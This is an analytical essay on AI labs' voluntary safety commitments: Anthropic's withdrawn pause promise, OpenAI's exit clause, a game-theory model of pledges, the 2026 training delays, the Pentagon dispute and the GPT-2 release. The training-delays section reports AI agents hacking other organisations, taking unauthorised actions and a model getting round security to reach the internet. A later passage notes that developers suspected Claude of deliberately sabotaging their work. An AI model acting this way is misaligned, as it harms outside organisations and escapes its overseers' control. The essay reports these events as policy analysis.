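OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) three months after the RSP, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework. By February 2025, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI also had frameworks, as Wildeford noted in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*.

OpenAI copied the idea of tying safeguards to capabilities, but its commitment to stop training was much narrower. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases a model that reaches the "High" threshold, but lets OpenAI keep training the model in the meantime. It requires safeguards during development only for models that reach the "Critical" threshold. OpenAI said it had no Critical models and expected to revise the framework before it had any, so it postponed the decision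 that Anthropic had tried to make in advance.

OpenAI's leaders also have the final say, since its internal safety group only makes recommendations. Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) reached the conclusion in their paper's title, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, by examining what the document demands, encourages and merely allows.

Altman conceded part of this in September 2026. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports him saying that the older frameworks, including RSPs, had focused mainly on releasing finished models and not on what happens while companies develop them. This is a fair description of OpenAI's framework, but less so of Anthropic's first policy, which had separate rules for training.

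### How conditions entered

An exit clause lets a company relax a safety promise if a rival does not match it. OpenAI added one in April 2025. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm the release rigorously. It would also have to judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

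These conditions are stricter than they look, because a company that invokes the clause has to admit it. But they offer less protection when several companies invoke such clauses. Suppose one careless release raises the risk a great deal. A second company can then truthfully say that weakening its own safeguards adds little, and so can a third, although the additions may together be large. Requiring a company to stay "more protective" than its rival also helps little if the rival has almost no safeguards.

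The idea predates OpenAI's clause. In 2023 the evaluation group METR, which had helped develop the RSP approach, suggested that companies leave themselves a way out if rivals' continued scaling became unacceptably dangerous. METR's version was more demanding than OpenAI's. A company would first have to exhaust other remedies, including lobbying hard for regulation, and then tell its employees, its board and the government that its own scaling was no longer safe.

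Anthropic, too, had always reserved the right to revise its policy, including if other developers did not make similar commitments. It also loosened several rules well before 2026. In October 2024 it doubled the maximum interval between full evaluations from three months to six, because the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often instead of thoroughly. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each new level before training models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it first activated its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic stopped requiring them to protect against sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main danger was many people misusing an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards) than from theft.

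Each change had a plausible reason, but critics noticed the direction of the changes. A forum post that month was titled *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*. After the changes, Anthropic still described the policy as "a public commitment" not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless adequate safeguards were in place.

### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

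Version 3.0 of the RSP, from 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations on its own because of a collective action problem. The overall danger depends on what every developer does, so one company's pause may not reduce it.

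The higher levels of the old policy were also very hard to reach, because they would have required Anthropic to protect its models against the most capable state hackers. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that found such security "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would betray the policy's purpose.

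Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was blunter. In a TIME interview that Duffy and Eadicicco quote in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, he said that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The change came in the same week as a Pentagon ultimatum over Claude's safeguards, though Duffy and Eadicicco found no clear link between the two.

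A promise to stop if a model proves dangerous gives a company a reason not to find the danger. The employee who led the rewrite had been pressing for it for a year. One reason they gave was that the existing policy put enormous pressure on staff to conclude that no model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. If Anthropic had declared that one had, the policy would have required it to stop or slow down, perhaps for years. The employee did not think they had made unreasonable judgements, but had felt the pressure.

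This is a serious problem, but Anthropic could have addressed it without withdrawing the promise, by letting outsiders decide when a model had crossed a threshold. In early 2026, however, it was still piloting external review and had few suitable reviewers. Any law that makes companies stop at a threshold will create the same pressure, so legislators can't avoid the problem by relying on the companies' own measurements.

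Anthropic replaced the promise with more disclosure. It publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades itself on them, but does not treat them as hard commitments. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report on the dangers of its models and its reasons for going ahead with them. In April it added that it might still pause in cases the policy does not cover, and in the July 2026 version it says it "would strongly consider" doing so.

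### Three firms and three kinds of promise

A simple game shows why companies want exit clauses, and what those clauses do to a shared promise. Suppose three equally matched firms each choose whether to hold back or move ahead. A firm's payoff depends on its own choice and on its rivals':

| The firm | Its two rivals | The firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Both hold back | 4 |
| Moves ahead | Both hold back | 6 |
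| Moves ahead | At least one moves ahead | 1 |
| Holds back | At least one moves ahead | 0 |

All three would rather hold back together (4 each) than race (1 each). But each does better by moving ahead, whatever its rivals do, so without a promise they race.

A firm that promises unconditionally to hold back gets a payoff of 0 as soon as one rival moves ahead, which is the situation Kaplan described. If the rival is careless, the promise is also unsafe for everyone, because the firm has given up its influence without stopping the race.

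Now suppose that each firm promises to hold back unless a rival moves ahead. If one firm breaks the promise, it releases the other two, and all three end up racing. The threat of release can also deter the first breach. Suppose the firms play for a year, and a firm that moves ahead earns at a rate of 6 until its rivals respond and 1 afterwards. If they respond after three months, it averages 2.25 over the year, less than the 4 it would have earned by keeping the promise. If they take nine months, it averages 4.75 and does better by breaking the promise. The break-even response time is just over seven months.

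So promises with exit clauses can be stable if firms quickly find out what their rivals are doing and can then catch up. AI developers may not meet either condition, because they train models in private and a lead may last. If the first mover kept earning 5 after its rivals responded, it would do better to break the promise however quickly they reacted.

False alarms are another weakness. If each of three firms has a 10% chance each year of moving ahead or wrongly appearing to, the chance that all three are still holding back is about 73% (0.9³) after one year and about 39% after three. A fourth firm that never promised anything can also release the other three from their promises by continuing development.

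Under an assurance pledge, by contrast, each firm promises to hold back, but the promise binds nobody until all three have signed. Suppose two have signed and the third refuses. All three go on racing and get 1 each, exactly as they would have without the pledge, so the first two lose nothing by signing. If the third signs, all three hold back and get 4 each. A firm that would prefer a joint pause therefore has no reason to wait for others to sign first, as it would with an unconditional promise.

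Firms are still tempted to cheat after the pledge takes effect. With these payoffs, a firm that cheats gains 2 if its rivals do not respond. The pledge is therefore stable only if breaking it brings a penalty greater than 2, such as a fine or lost customers, or if rivals can detect a breach and respond quickly. If moving ahead alone were worth only 3, perhaps because the firm feared causing a disaster, no penalty would be necessary. The firms would then be in what Roussel and colleagues call Trust, where each will pause if it is confident that the others will.

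A pledge with an exit clause produces some restraint immediately, but one breach can end it. An assurance pledge doesn't take effect until the last firm signs, so a firm that thinks the danger is exaggerated can block it indefinitely. The other firms could let the pledge take effect without the holdout, but only if the holdout is too far behind to matter.

Anthropic's current policy has elements of both. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their overall standard, and will delay development until it does. This is close to an assurance pledge, except that competitors sign nothing and Anthropic judges whether they meet the condition. If Anthropic is clearly in the lead, it will delay as needed, but only as long as it believes the lead is significant.

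That leaves out the case people worry about most, where Anthropic is level with a careless rival. The commitments also apply only to models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. The employee who led the rewrite expected the commitments to do little good or harm.

### Whether a withdrawn promise is worse than none

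The case against Anthropic is that breaking its promise did more damage than never making it would have. Rivals learned that even the most safety-minded company would weaken its pledge when keeping it became expensive, so they had less reason to trust or match the next one. Opponents of regulation could now point to a company that had tried restraint and called it unworkable.

However, Google and OpenAI had loosened their own commitments before Anthropic did. Wildeford recounts that Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, then removed the promise in early 2025, citing competition. OpenAI added its exit clause ten months before Anthropic's withdrawal. If Anthropic's change made other companies less careful, their behavior after February 2026 should show it, but some of them became more cautious later that year.

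The effect on politics is harder to judge, because the withdrawal supports two opposite conclusions. One legislator might decide that companies never meant what they said about safety, while another might decide that if even Anthropic can't hold back alone, the government must step in. Anthropic has encouraged the second conclusion. In June 2026 it said the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI had written a day earlier that democratic governments should ultimately set the rules, not "private companies acting alone".

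Anthropic's main defence is that keeping the promise unconditionally could let the least careful developer take the lead. The earlier example of a careful developer and a more dangerous rival shows that this can happen, but not that it would have happened here. Anthropic did not publish an estimate of how much more dangerous its rivals were or how far ahead they would have pulled.

Some people in the safety movement think the defence overlooks how a halt would affect others. If a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars announced that it had stopped work because its product might kill everyone, they argue, governments would have to take notice, and other companies would learn that coordination was possible. The employee who led the rewrite expected that, in the political climate of early 2026, observers would instead think Anthropic deluded, and rivals would find it easier to raise money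 and recruit. The employee added that a proposal for everyone to stop is more credible when it comes from the leading company. Nobody has tried such a halt, and which side is right probably depends on how convincing the evidence of danger is at the time.

A second defence is that the promise had effects that have outlasted it. Anthropic kept the protections it had built for ASL-3, and its Risk Reports give outsiders more to criticise than the promise did. Wildeford also points out that courts often judge negligence by what similar companies do, so a voluntary practice can become a legal standard if enough companies adopt it. But if no frontier company promises to pause, a court has less reason to think that a careful one would.

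Anthropic's promise probably did more good than harm compared with making no promise, because it sped up real safeguards and gave rivals a template to copy. It looks worse than a narrower promise that Anthropic could have kept. The employee who led the rewrite of the policy would have wanted a far less ambitious one in 2023 if it had been clear how people would treat later changes, and accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

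### The training delays of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both held back some of their work later in 2026, when neither had a general promise to do so. This suggests that Anthropic's earlier promise had not been the main thing holding it back. The delays began after AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists these and later incidents.

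| Announced in 2026 | Company | What it held back | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models intended for release; its largest planned training run, with no end date | An attack by its agents, and the growing risk of testing models internally |
| 1 September | Anthropic | Several weeks of higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Its own agents' unauthorised actions |
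| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model had got round security to reach the internet |
| 28 September | OpenAI | The rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra | Its researchers' safety concerns |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | A precaution |

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI combined its August pause with a shift of resources towards safety. Two weeks later, Anthropic became the second leading lab to reveal a pause (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set security criteria before returning, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Most of the paused training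 had resumed by the time of the Axios report, which observed that both companies were slowing some of their work but "neither is stopping".

OpenAI's September pause shows that a company can stop training without having promised to. OpenAI stopped both training and evaluation because a model had escaped its controls, the kind of danger Anthropic's containment rules were meant to prevent. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI said the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. But OpenAI was responding to a visible failure, whereas Anthropic's old RSP was supposed to make a company stop before anything went wrong.

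Anthropic's November delay was different in that no incident had prompted it. Amodei announced that pretraining, the first stage of a model's training, would begin in January instead of November, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Some headlines said, not quite accurately, that Anthropic had paused the release of its next model. The release would come after pretraining, and Anthropic could recover some of the lost time by hurrying the stages in between. Separately, the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models and pushed back the full internal use of one, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*.

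The 14-day wait that Amodei announced with the delay applies only to models that advance the frontier, and only to their use in research on making later models more capable. Amodei recommends a much longer wait of 60 to 90 days for the industry. The new RSP has a similar gap between what Anthropic will do alone and what it thinks everyone should do.

Six weeks is a substantial concession when leads are this short. Amodei estimates, according to WPXI, that the leading American companies are usually within a few months of each other and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. On those figures, the delay could use up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, or between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. Anthropic used the time partly to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

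Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher that day and closed up 15.9%. This does not show that the delay caused the rise, because the stock had swung widely since its listing and rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in code-breaking had circulated over the weekend. But a delay is a weaker signal when the company expects to be rewarded for it rather than punished, and Anthropic now knows that it can announce one without its share price collapsing.

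The RSP's commitments about competitors probably did not require the November delay, because American companies were only months apart and Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence that no rival would soon catch up. That supports Anthropic's claim that it did not need a binding promise to act. It also means that nothing in the policy prevents Anthropic from ending the delay in January, when it alone will decide whether it is satisfied.

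### How rivals responded

Rivals' first responses were mixed. In August, Meta was speeding up while OpenAI slowed down, as the title of PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* suggests. Earlier that month, Meta had reported that its own AI had hacked another company during a test. There is no evidence that Meta sped up because OpenAI had slowed down, but exit clauses are written for situations like this, where a rival has had the same kind of accident and still does not slow down.

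OpenAI did not use Meta as an excuse, and in September Altman told staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with other labs. Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that agreement could be difficult. Altman also said that OpenAI now writes a safety case, an explicit argument that a training run is safe enough, before any major reinforcement learning run. He said that companies need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption, and added that OpenAI did not mean stopping by "pacing".

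OpenAI published an essay on the same day as Anthropic's November announcement. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, the essay proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before they passed each capability threshold. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI wanted shared standards so that cautious labs would not be at a disadvantage, and that OpenAI complained it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether others follow comparable rules.

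The same problem makes exit clauses fragile in the three-firm game. OpenAI can't respond quickly to a breach it can't see, and it may respond to one that never happened. Its plan to keep publishing a measure of its models' capabilities would help a little. The outside evaluators that Anthropic has let in would also help, if they can tell rivals that a delay is real. Anthropic has asked for a "lawful, verifiable, effective" way to coordinate the pace of development, but neither company has offered a pledge that would bind it once the others had signed.

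Anthropic and OpenAI have instead made new promises that depend on their own judgement. Amodei wrote in November that if Anthropic came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to say the same. Anthropic's 2023 policy named tests that a model might fail. The new promises sound stronger, but they give outsiders no comparable way to tell when Amodei or Altman should have changed their minds.

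## Refusing a government customer: the Pentagon dispute

On 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, Dario Amodei met the US secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, and refused to give up two other safety commitments, which barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Three days later the government banned Anthropic from federal work. In the lawsuits that followed, a court ruled that safety limits built into a model can count as a security risk.

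### From contract to blacklist

The fullest account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the government was looser than its policy for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but it had always contained the two limits. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a danger at the time, and gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

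In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction on Claude and allow it "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, which covered autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 9 January 2026, seven weeks before Anthropic's final refusal, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every Pentagon contract for AI services, not just Anthropic's.

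Two incidents made the Pentagon more suspicious. In one, an Anthropic executive talking with a software vendor questioned the use of Claude in an overseas operation. Media reports identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to this use, and Lin saw no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop it.

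The other was a meeting in December 2025. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, recalled Anthropic's leaders saying that officials would have to call the company in real time if they wanted an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander could reasonably worry about having to phone a supplier in the middle of an operation.

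At the February meeting, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

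More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the label and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. Both men gave the Pentagon up to six months to phase out Claude, so it would keep using a product it had just called a security risk. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal papers, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

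### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own agreement on the day of the break, said that it contained similar limits, and later amended the terms. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He was describing a competitor that had just taken his customer, so the contract's terms are better evidence than his opinion of them.

If OpenAI's limits only forbid what the law already forbids, the Pentagon got the "all lawful uses" terms it had demanded from Anthropic, and OpenAI's claim to similar protection means little. If the limits also forbid some lawful uses, OpenAI won a concession that Hegseth had said no supplier could have. The Pentagon would then have needed some other reason to punish Anthropic, which is roughly what Lin concluded.

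### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth had signed two letters, each labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk under a different law. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that challenges under one law go to an ordinary federal trial court, while challenges under the other go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. It won in the California trial court in August and lost in the D.C. Circuit in September.

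| | California trial court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Type of conduct | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
| Need for a bad motive | Yes | No |
| Cause of the exclusion | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
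| Notice to Anthropic | The government had to give it beforehand | Afterwards was soon enough |

Lin held that § 3252 covers covert sabotage, not a company's open insistence on contract terms. The Pentagon had claimed that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. The government stopped defending that claim after Anthropic showed that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Lin also doubted that officials believed in the danger. Hegseth had considered treating Claude as essential to national security only days before he labelled Anthropic a threat, and by April the White House was discussing ways to work with Anthropic on its newer Mythos model.

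Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. Section 4713 covers a risk that someone will "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation. Katsas held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, even if the company has "noble intentions". The holding depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusion about the narrower law.

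By then, according to Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*, the government had a new argument, that Anthropic might secretly train limits into a future model before delivering it and the Pentagon's tests might miss them. This is harder to disprove than a claim about a remote off switch. But any supplier could do the same, and Lin noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than other opaque AI models. The majority did have some evidence specific to Anthropic. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In the one case Lin described, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

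Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts, because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" in the statute. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements pointed to a different kind of threat.

### What the courts made of Anthropic's criticism

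Both courts held that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety. They disagreed about free speech because they reached different conclusions about what had changed just before the government acted, not because the two laws are worded differently.

Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces Katsas's reasoning. Katsas pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI for years and still won a large contract. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January 2026, and acted only after Anthropic refused the contract term. Lin pointed out that Anthropic had kept its two limits for years without trouble. The government threatened the "supply chain risk" label only after the argument became public, and imposed it the day after Amodei's statement.

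That statement was both a refusal and a criticism, so its timing does not reveal which of the two provoked the government. Lin had better evidence in the memo Michael wrote to justify the label, where Michael cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason for treating the company as a greater risk. Lin was also ruling on measures much broader than the Pentagon's decision to stop buying Claude. A rejected contract term might explain that decision, but it hardly explains why the housing finance regulator had to stop too.

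The courts also applied different tests. In Washington, Anthropic had to prove that its speech caused the exclusion. In California, it had to show only that its speech was a substantial factor, and the government then had to prove that it would have excluded the company anyway.

Together the rulings give an AI company some protection when it criticises the government, but much less when it refuses the government's terms. After the September ruling the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but the ruling did not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

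### Safety training as a security risk

The loss in Washington matters more as a precedent than the win in California. A trial court's decision does not bind other courts, but companies generally have to challenge exclusions under § 4713 in the D.C. Circuit. Katsas's interpretation will govern those challenges unless the full court, the Supreme Court or Congress changes it.

Every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so in this sense they all manipulate their products. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* warns that the reasoning could extend well beyond AI, to a software company that can send out updates or cut off customers who don't pay. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Henderson's view that a contractor with limits the Pentagon dislikes must now "agree to the Secretary's demands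 or risk being designated a national security threat".

Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must still find a significant risk to national security and conclude that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Katsas also relied on the history of this dispute. In his account, the Pentagon was worried because Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". A supplier that accepts all lawful uses but trains its model to refuse bomb-making instructions is probably at little risk of exclusion.

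Another company that considers its model too unreliable to choose human targets now knows that saying so in a contract, and training the model accordingly, could get it labelled a threat. Anthropic's refusal could therefore defeat its own aim, by giving suppliers a reason to accept all lawful uses and perhaps to build fewer refusals into the models they sell to the military.

The ruling may not last, because Anthropic has asked for a rehearing. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the company filed its request on 13 October, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". Foretek's (2026) *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted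 in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Whether the refusal defeated its aim

Anthropic has probably achieved its narrow aim of keeping Claude out of two kinds of work. MeriTalk reports that by June 2026 the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of its move to other suppliers and was installing OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini on classified networks.

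Anthropic's broader aim was to keep AI from being used for mass surveillance and autonomous killing. If it had signed, the Pentagon would have had Claude for all lawful uses, along with rival companies' models. By refusing, Anthropic denied the Pentagon one model for purposes that other models could soon serve. The refusal was nearly futile, but it wasn't self-defeating. It also didn't cause the "any lawful use" policy, which Hegseth had already imposed on everyone.

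Anthropic lost influence inside the Pentagon. During the negotiations, Amodei had explained in detail how Claude could fail and what safeguards might help. Hegseth said the other suppliers had never raised such concerns. If that was true, the Pentagon replaced the supplier most likely to warn it about the disputed uses with suppliers less likely to do so. This may have made those uses somewhat more dangerous, although officials who had rejected Anthropic's advice might have kept rejecting it.

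Anthropic could also have left quietly. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. If Lin is right that the publicity provoked the government, a private exit might have avoided both the label and the precedent. If Katsas is right that the refusal alone was enough, Anthropic could have avoided the label only by giving in.

But a quiet exit would have given up the public support that Anthropic gained. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from 149 former judges, retired military officers, Catholic theologians, the American Civil Liberties Union and the libertarian Cato Institute. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed one in a personal capacity. The government had only one outside brief before the September ruling. If this attention helped persuade OpenAI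 to amend its agreement, Anthropic's refusal also put some limits on a rival, which private negotiations could hardly have done.

The refusal cost Anthropic less than it had feared. The company told the court that the government's measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than a hundred alarmed business customers wrote to it. By September, though, its reported valuation had passed $900 billion. Anthropic could not have known this in February, so the refusal still counts as a costly signal. A smaller company might not survive the same treatment.

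Anthropic's refusal has so far done little to prevent the military uses the company opposed, and it has probably not made them more likely. But if the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands and other suppliers respond to the precedent by dropping their limits, the refusal will have served Anthropic's aim less well than leaving quietly would have, even though the government chose to turn a contract dispute into a security case.

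### Who should decide

The government's main argument is democratic. Voters elect the president, who directs the military within laws that Congress passes, and nobody elected Amodei. Katsas warned that an overly restricted model might shut down during an operation, or an unrestricted one might invent targets for lethal force. He wrote that weighing these dangers is a job for the president and the secretary of war. Michael put it more crudely after the ruling, saying that soldiers would sleep better knowing that no company could "insert their opinions in the chain of command".

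Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. Anthropic held that a supplier may still decide what it sells and for what purpose. Hegseth's own remark that he had plenty of other vendors supports this, because a company cannot veto the decisions of a customer who can buy elsewhere. Both courts accepted that the Pentagon was free to stop buying Claude.

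Anthropic's case is stronger for weapons than for surveillance. Its developers know better than any general how often Claude makes mistakes, so they speak as experts when they call it too unreliable to choose targets. They made a similar technical point about surveillance, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But Anthropic also argued that the law had fallen behind the technology, which is a political judgement that an AI company has no special authority to make.

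The government's argument would be stronger if more companies agreed with Anthropic. When one supplier refuses, the Pentagon can turn to others. If every frontier developer adopted the same two limits, as a successful race to the top would require, a few executives really would have a veto over lawful military policy. Congress could avoid this by writing the limits into law, which would bind the Pentagon whichever model it bought.

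### The June withdrawal order

The government used a different power against Anthropic on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department invoked export controls to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, treats the order as part of a wider pattern. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary arrangement giving the government early access to top models and expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. The analysis argues that, in practice, officials were deciding which models companies could release.

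Anthropic's own warnings may have prompted the order. It had spent months telling the public how dangerous its best models could be, and an official who believed it would have had good reason to intervene. This explanation is conjecture, as is the idea that the order was further punishment for the February dispute. OpenAI also limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, which suggests that officials were worried about more than one company. Even if Anthropic's warnings did prompt the order, they did not clearly defeat their purpose, because Anthropic had said that same month that the world should be able to slow AI down.

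The Pentagon case provides firmer evidence that opponents have used Anthropic's warnings against the company. In November, a think tank aligned with Trump urged the D.C. Circuit not to rehear the case and cited Anthropic's own statements about the threats that frontier models pose (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*).

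## Backlash against safety measures that users or staff did not accept

The Pentagon objected to limits stated openly in Anthropic's usage policy, and in June 2026 the company's other customers objected to one it had designed to go unnoticed. By November, some developers believed that Claude was deliberately ruining their work. OpenAI had earlier faced backlash for holding back a language model in 2019 and for its board's removal of Sam Altman in 2023.

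### When criticism becomes backlash

Anger at one safety measure becomes backlash only when it spreads to other safety measures. A researcher who resents hidden limits on AI research may still accept a filter that blocks advice on biological weapons. In that case, the company can fix the hidden limits without losing anything else.

The clearest sign that backlash has spread from one safety measure to others would be people opposing a measure that lacks the feature they first objected to. Other signs would be people whom the original measure never affected citing it as a reason to oppose other measures, or officials, customers or employees acting differently because of it. The best evidence would be surveys of the same people before and after, but researchers don't know to run the first survey before an unexpected event, so most of the evidence is what people wrote and did. We also have to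 subtract existing distrust, because people who always thought AI safety was marketing will welcome any new example.

### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any opening sentence for several fairly coherent paragraphs. The full model had about 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but OpenAI published only a version less than a tenth that size. It cited "concerns about malicious applications", such as fake news, impersonation and automated spam, and called the decision an experiment in responsible disclosure.

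OpenAI announced that it was withholding the full GPT-2 model and explained why, but it showed the model to some journalists before most researchers could try it. Many researchers were annoyed. Anima Anandkumar, who led machine learning research at Nvidia, accused the company of spreading fear and making its results impossible to reproduce. Others pointed out that GPT-2 was mostly a bigger version of a known design, so withholding it would hinder academics on small budgets more than it would hinder a hostile government. Headlines about an AI too dangerous to release also gave OpenAI a lot of free publicity, which made its stated reason look like a sales pitch.

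OpenAI had acknowledged from the start that others could copy GPT-2, and hoped only to buy time for discussion. That summer Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had built his own version and would publish it. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI staff, partly because he did not want to undermine the idea that developers should think before releasing something. In August two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a model of the same size and estimated that the computing had cost about $50,000.

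OpenAI released medium-sized versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model in November, along with what it had learned. In an early test by its partners at Cornell University, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. In a later survey, people rated the credibility of the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 and that of the next largest version 6.72. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI said it had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far".

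The last stage of GPT-2's delayed release gave people little protection, because the version already public was almost as convincing as the full model. The lack of misuse may mean that GPT-2 was never very dangerous, or that the delay discouraged people from trying to misuse it. The Brown model had been available for more than two months by November, which favours the first explanation, though propagandists may have been slow to take up a new tool.

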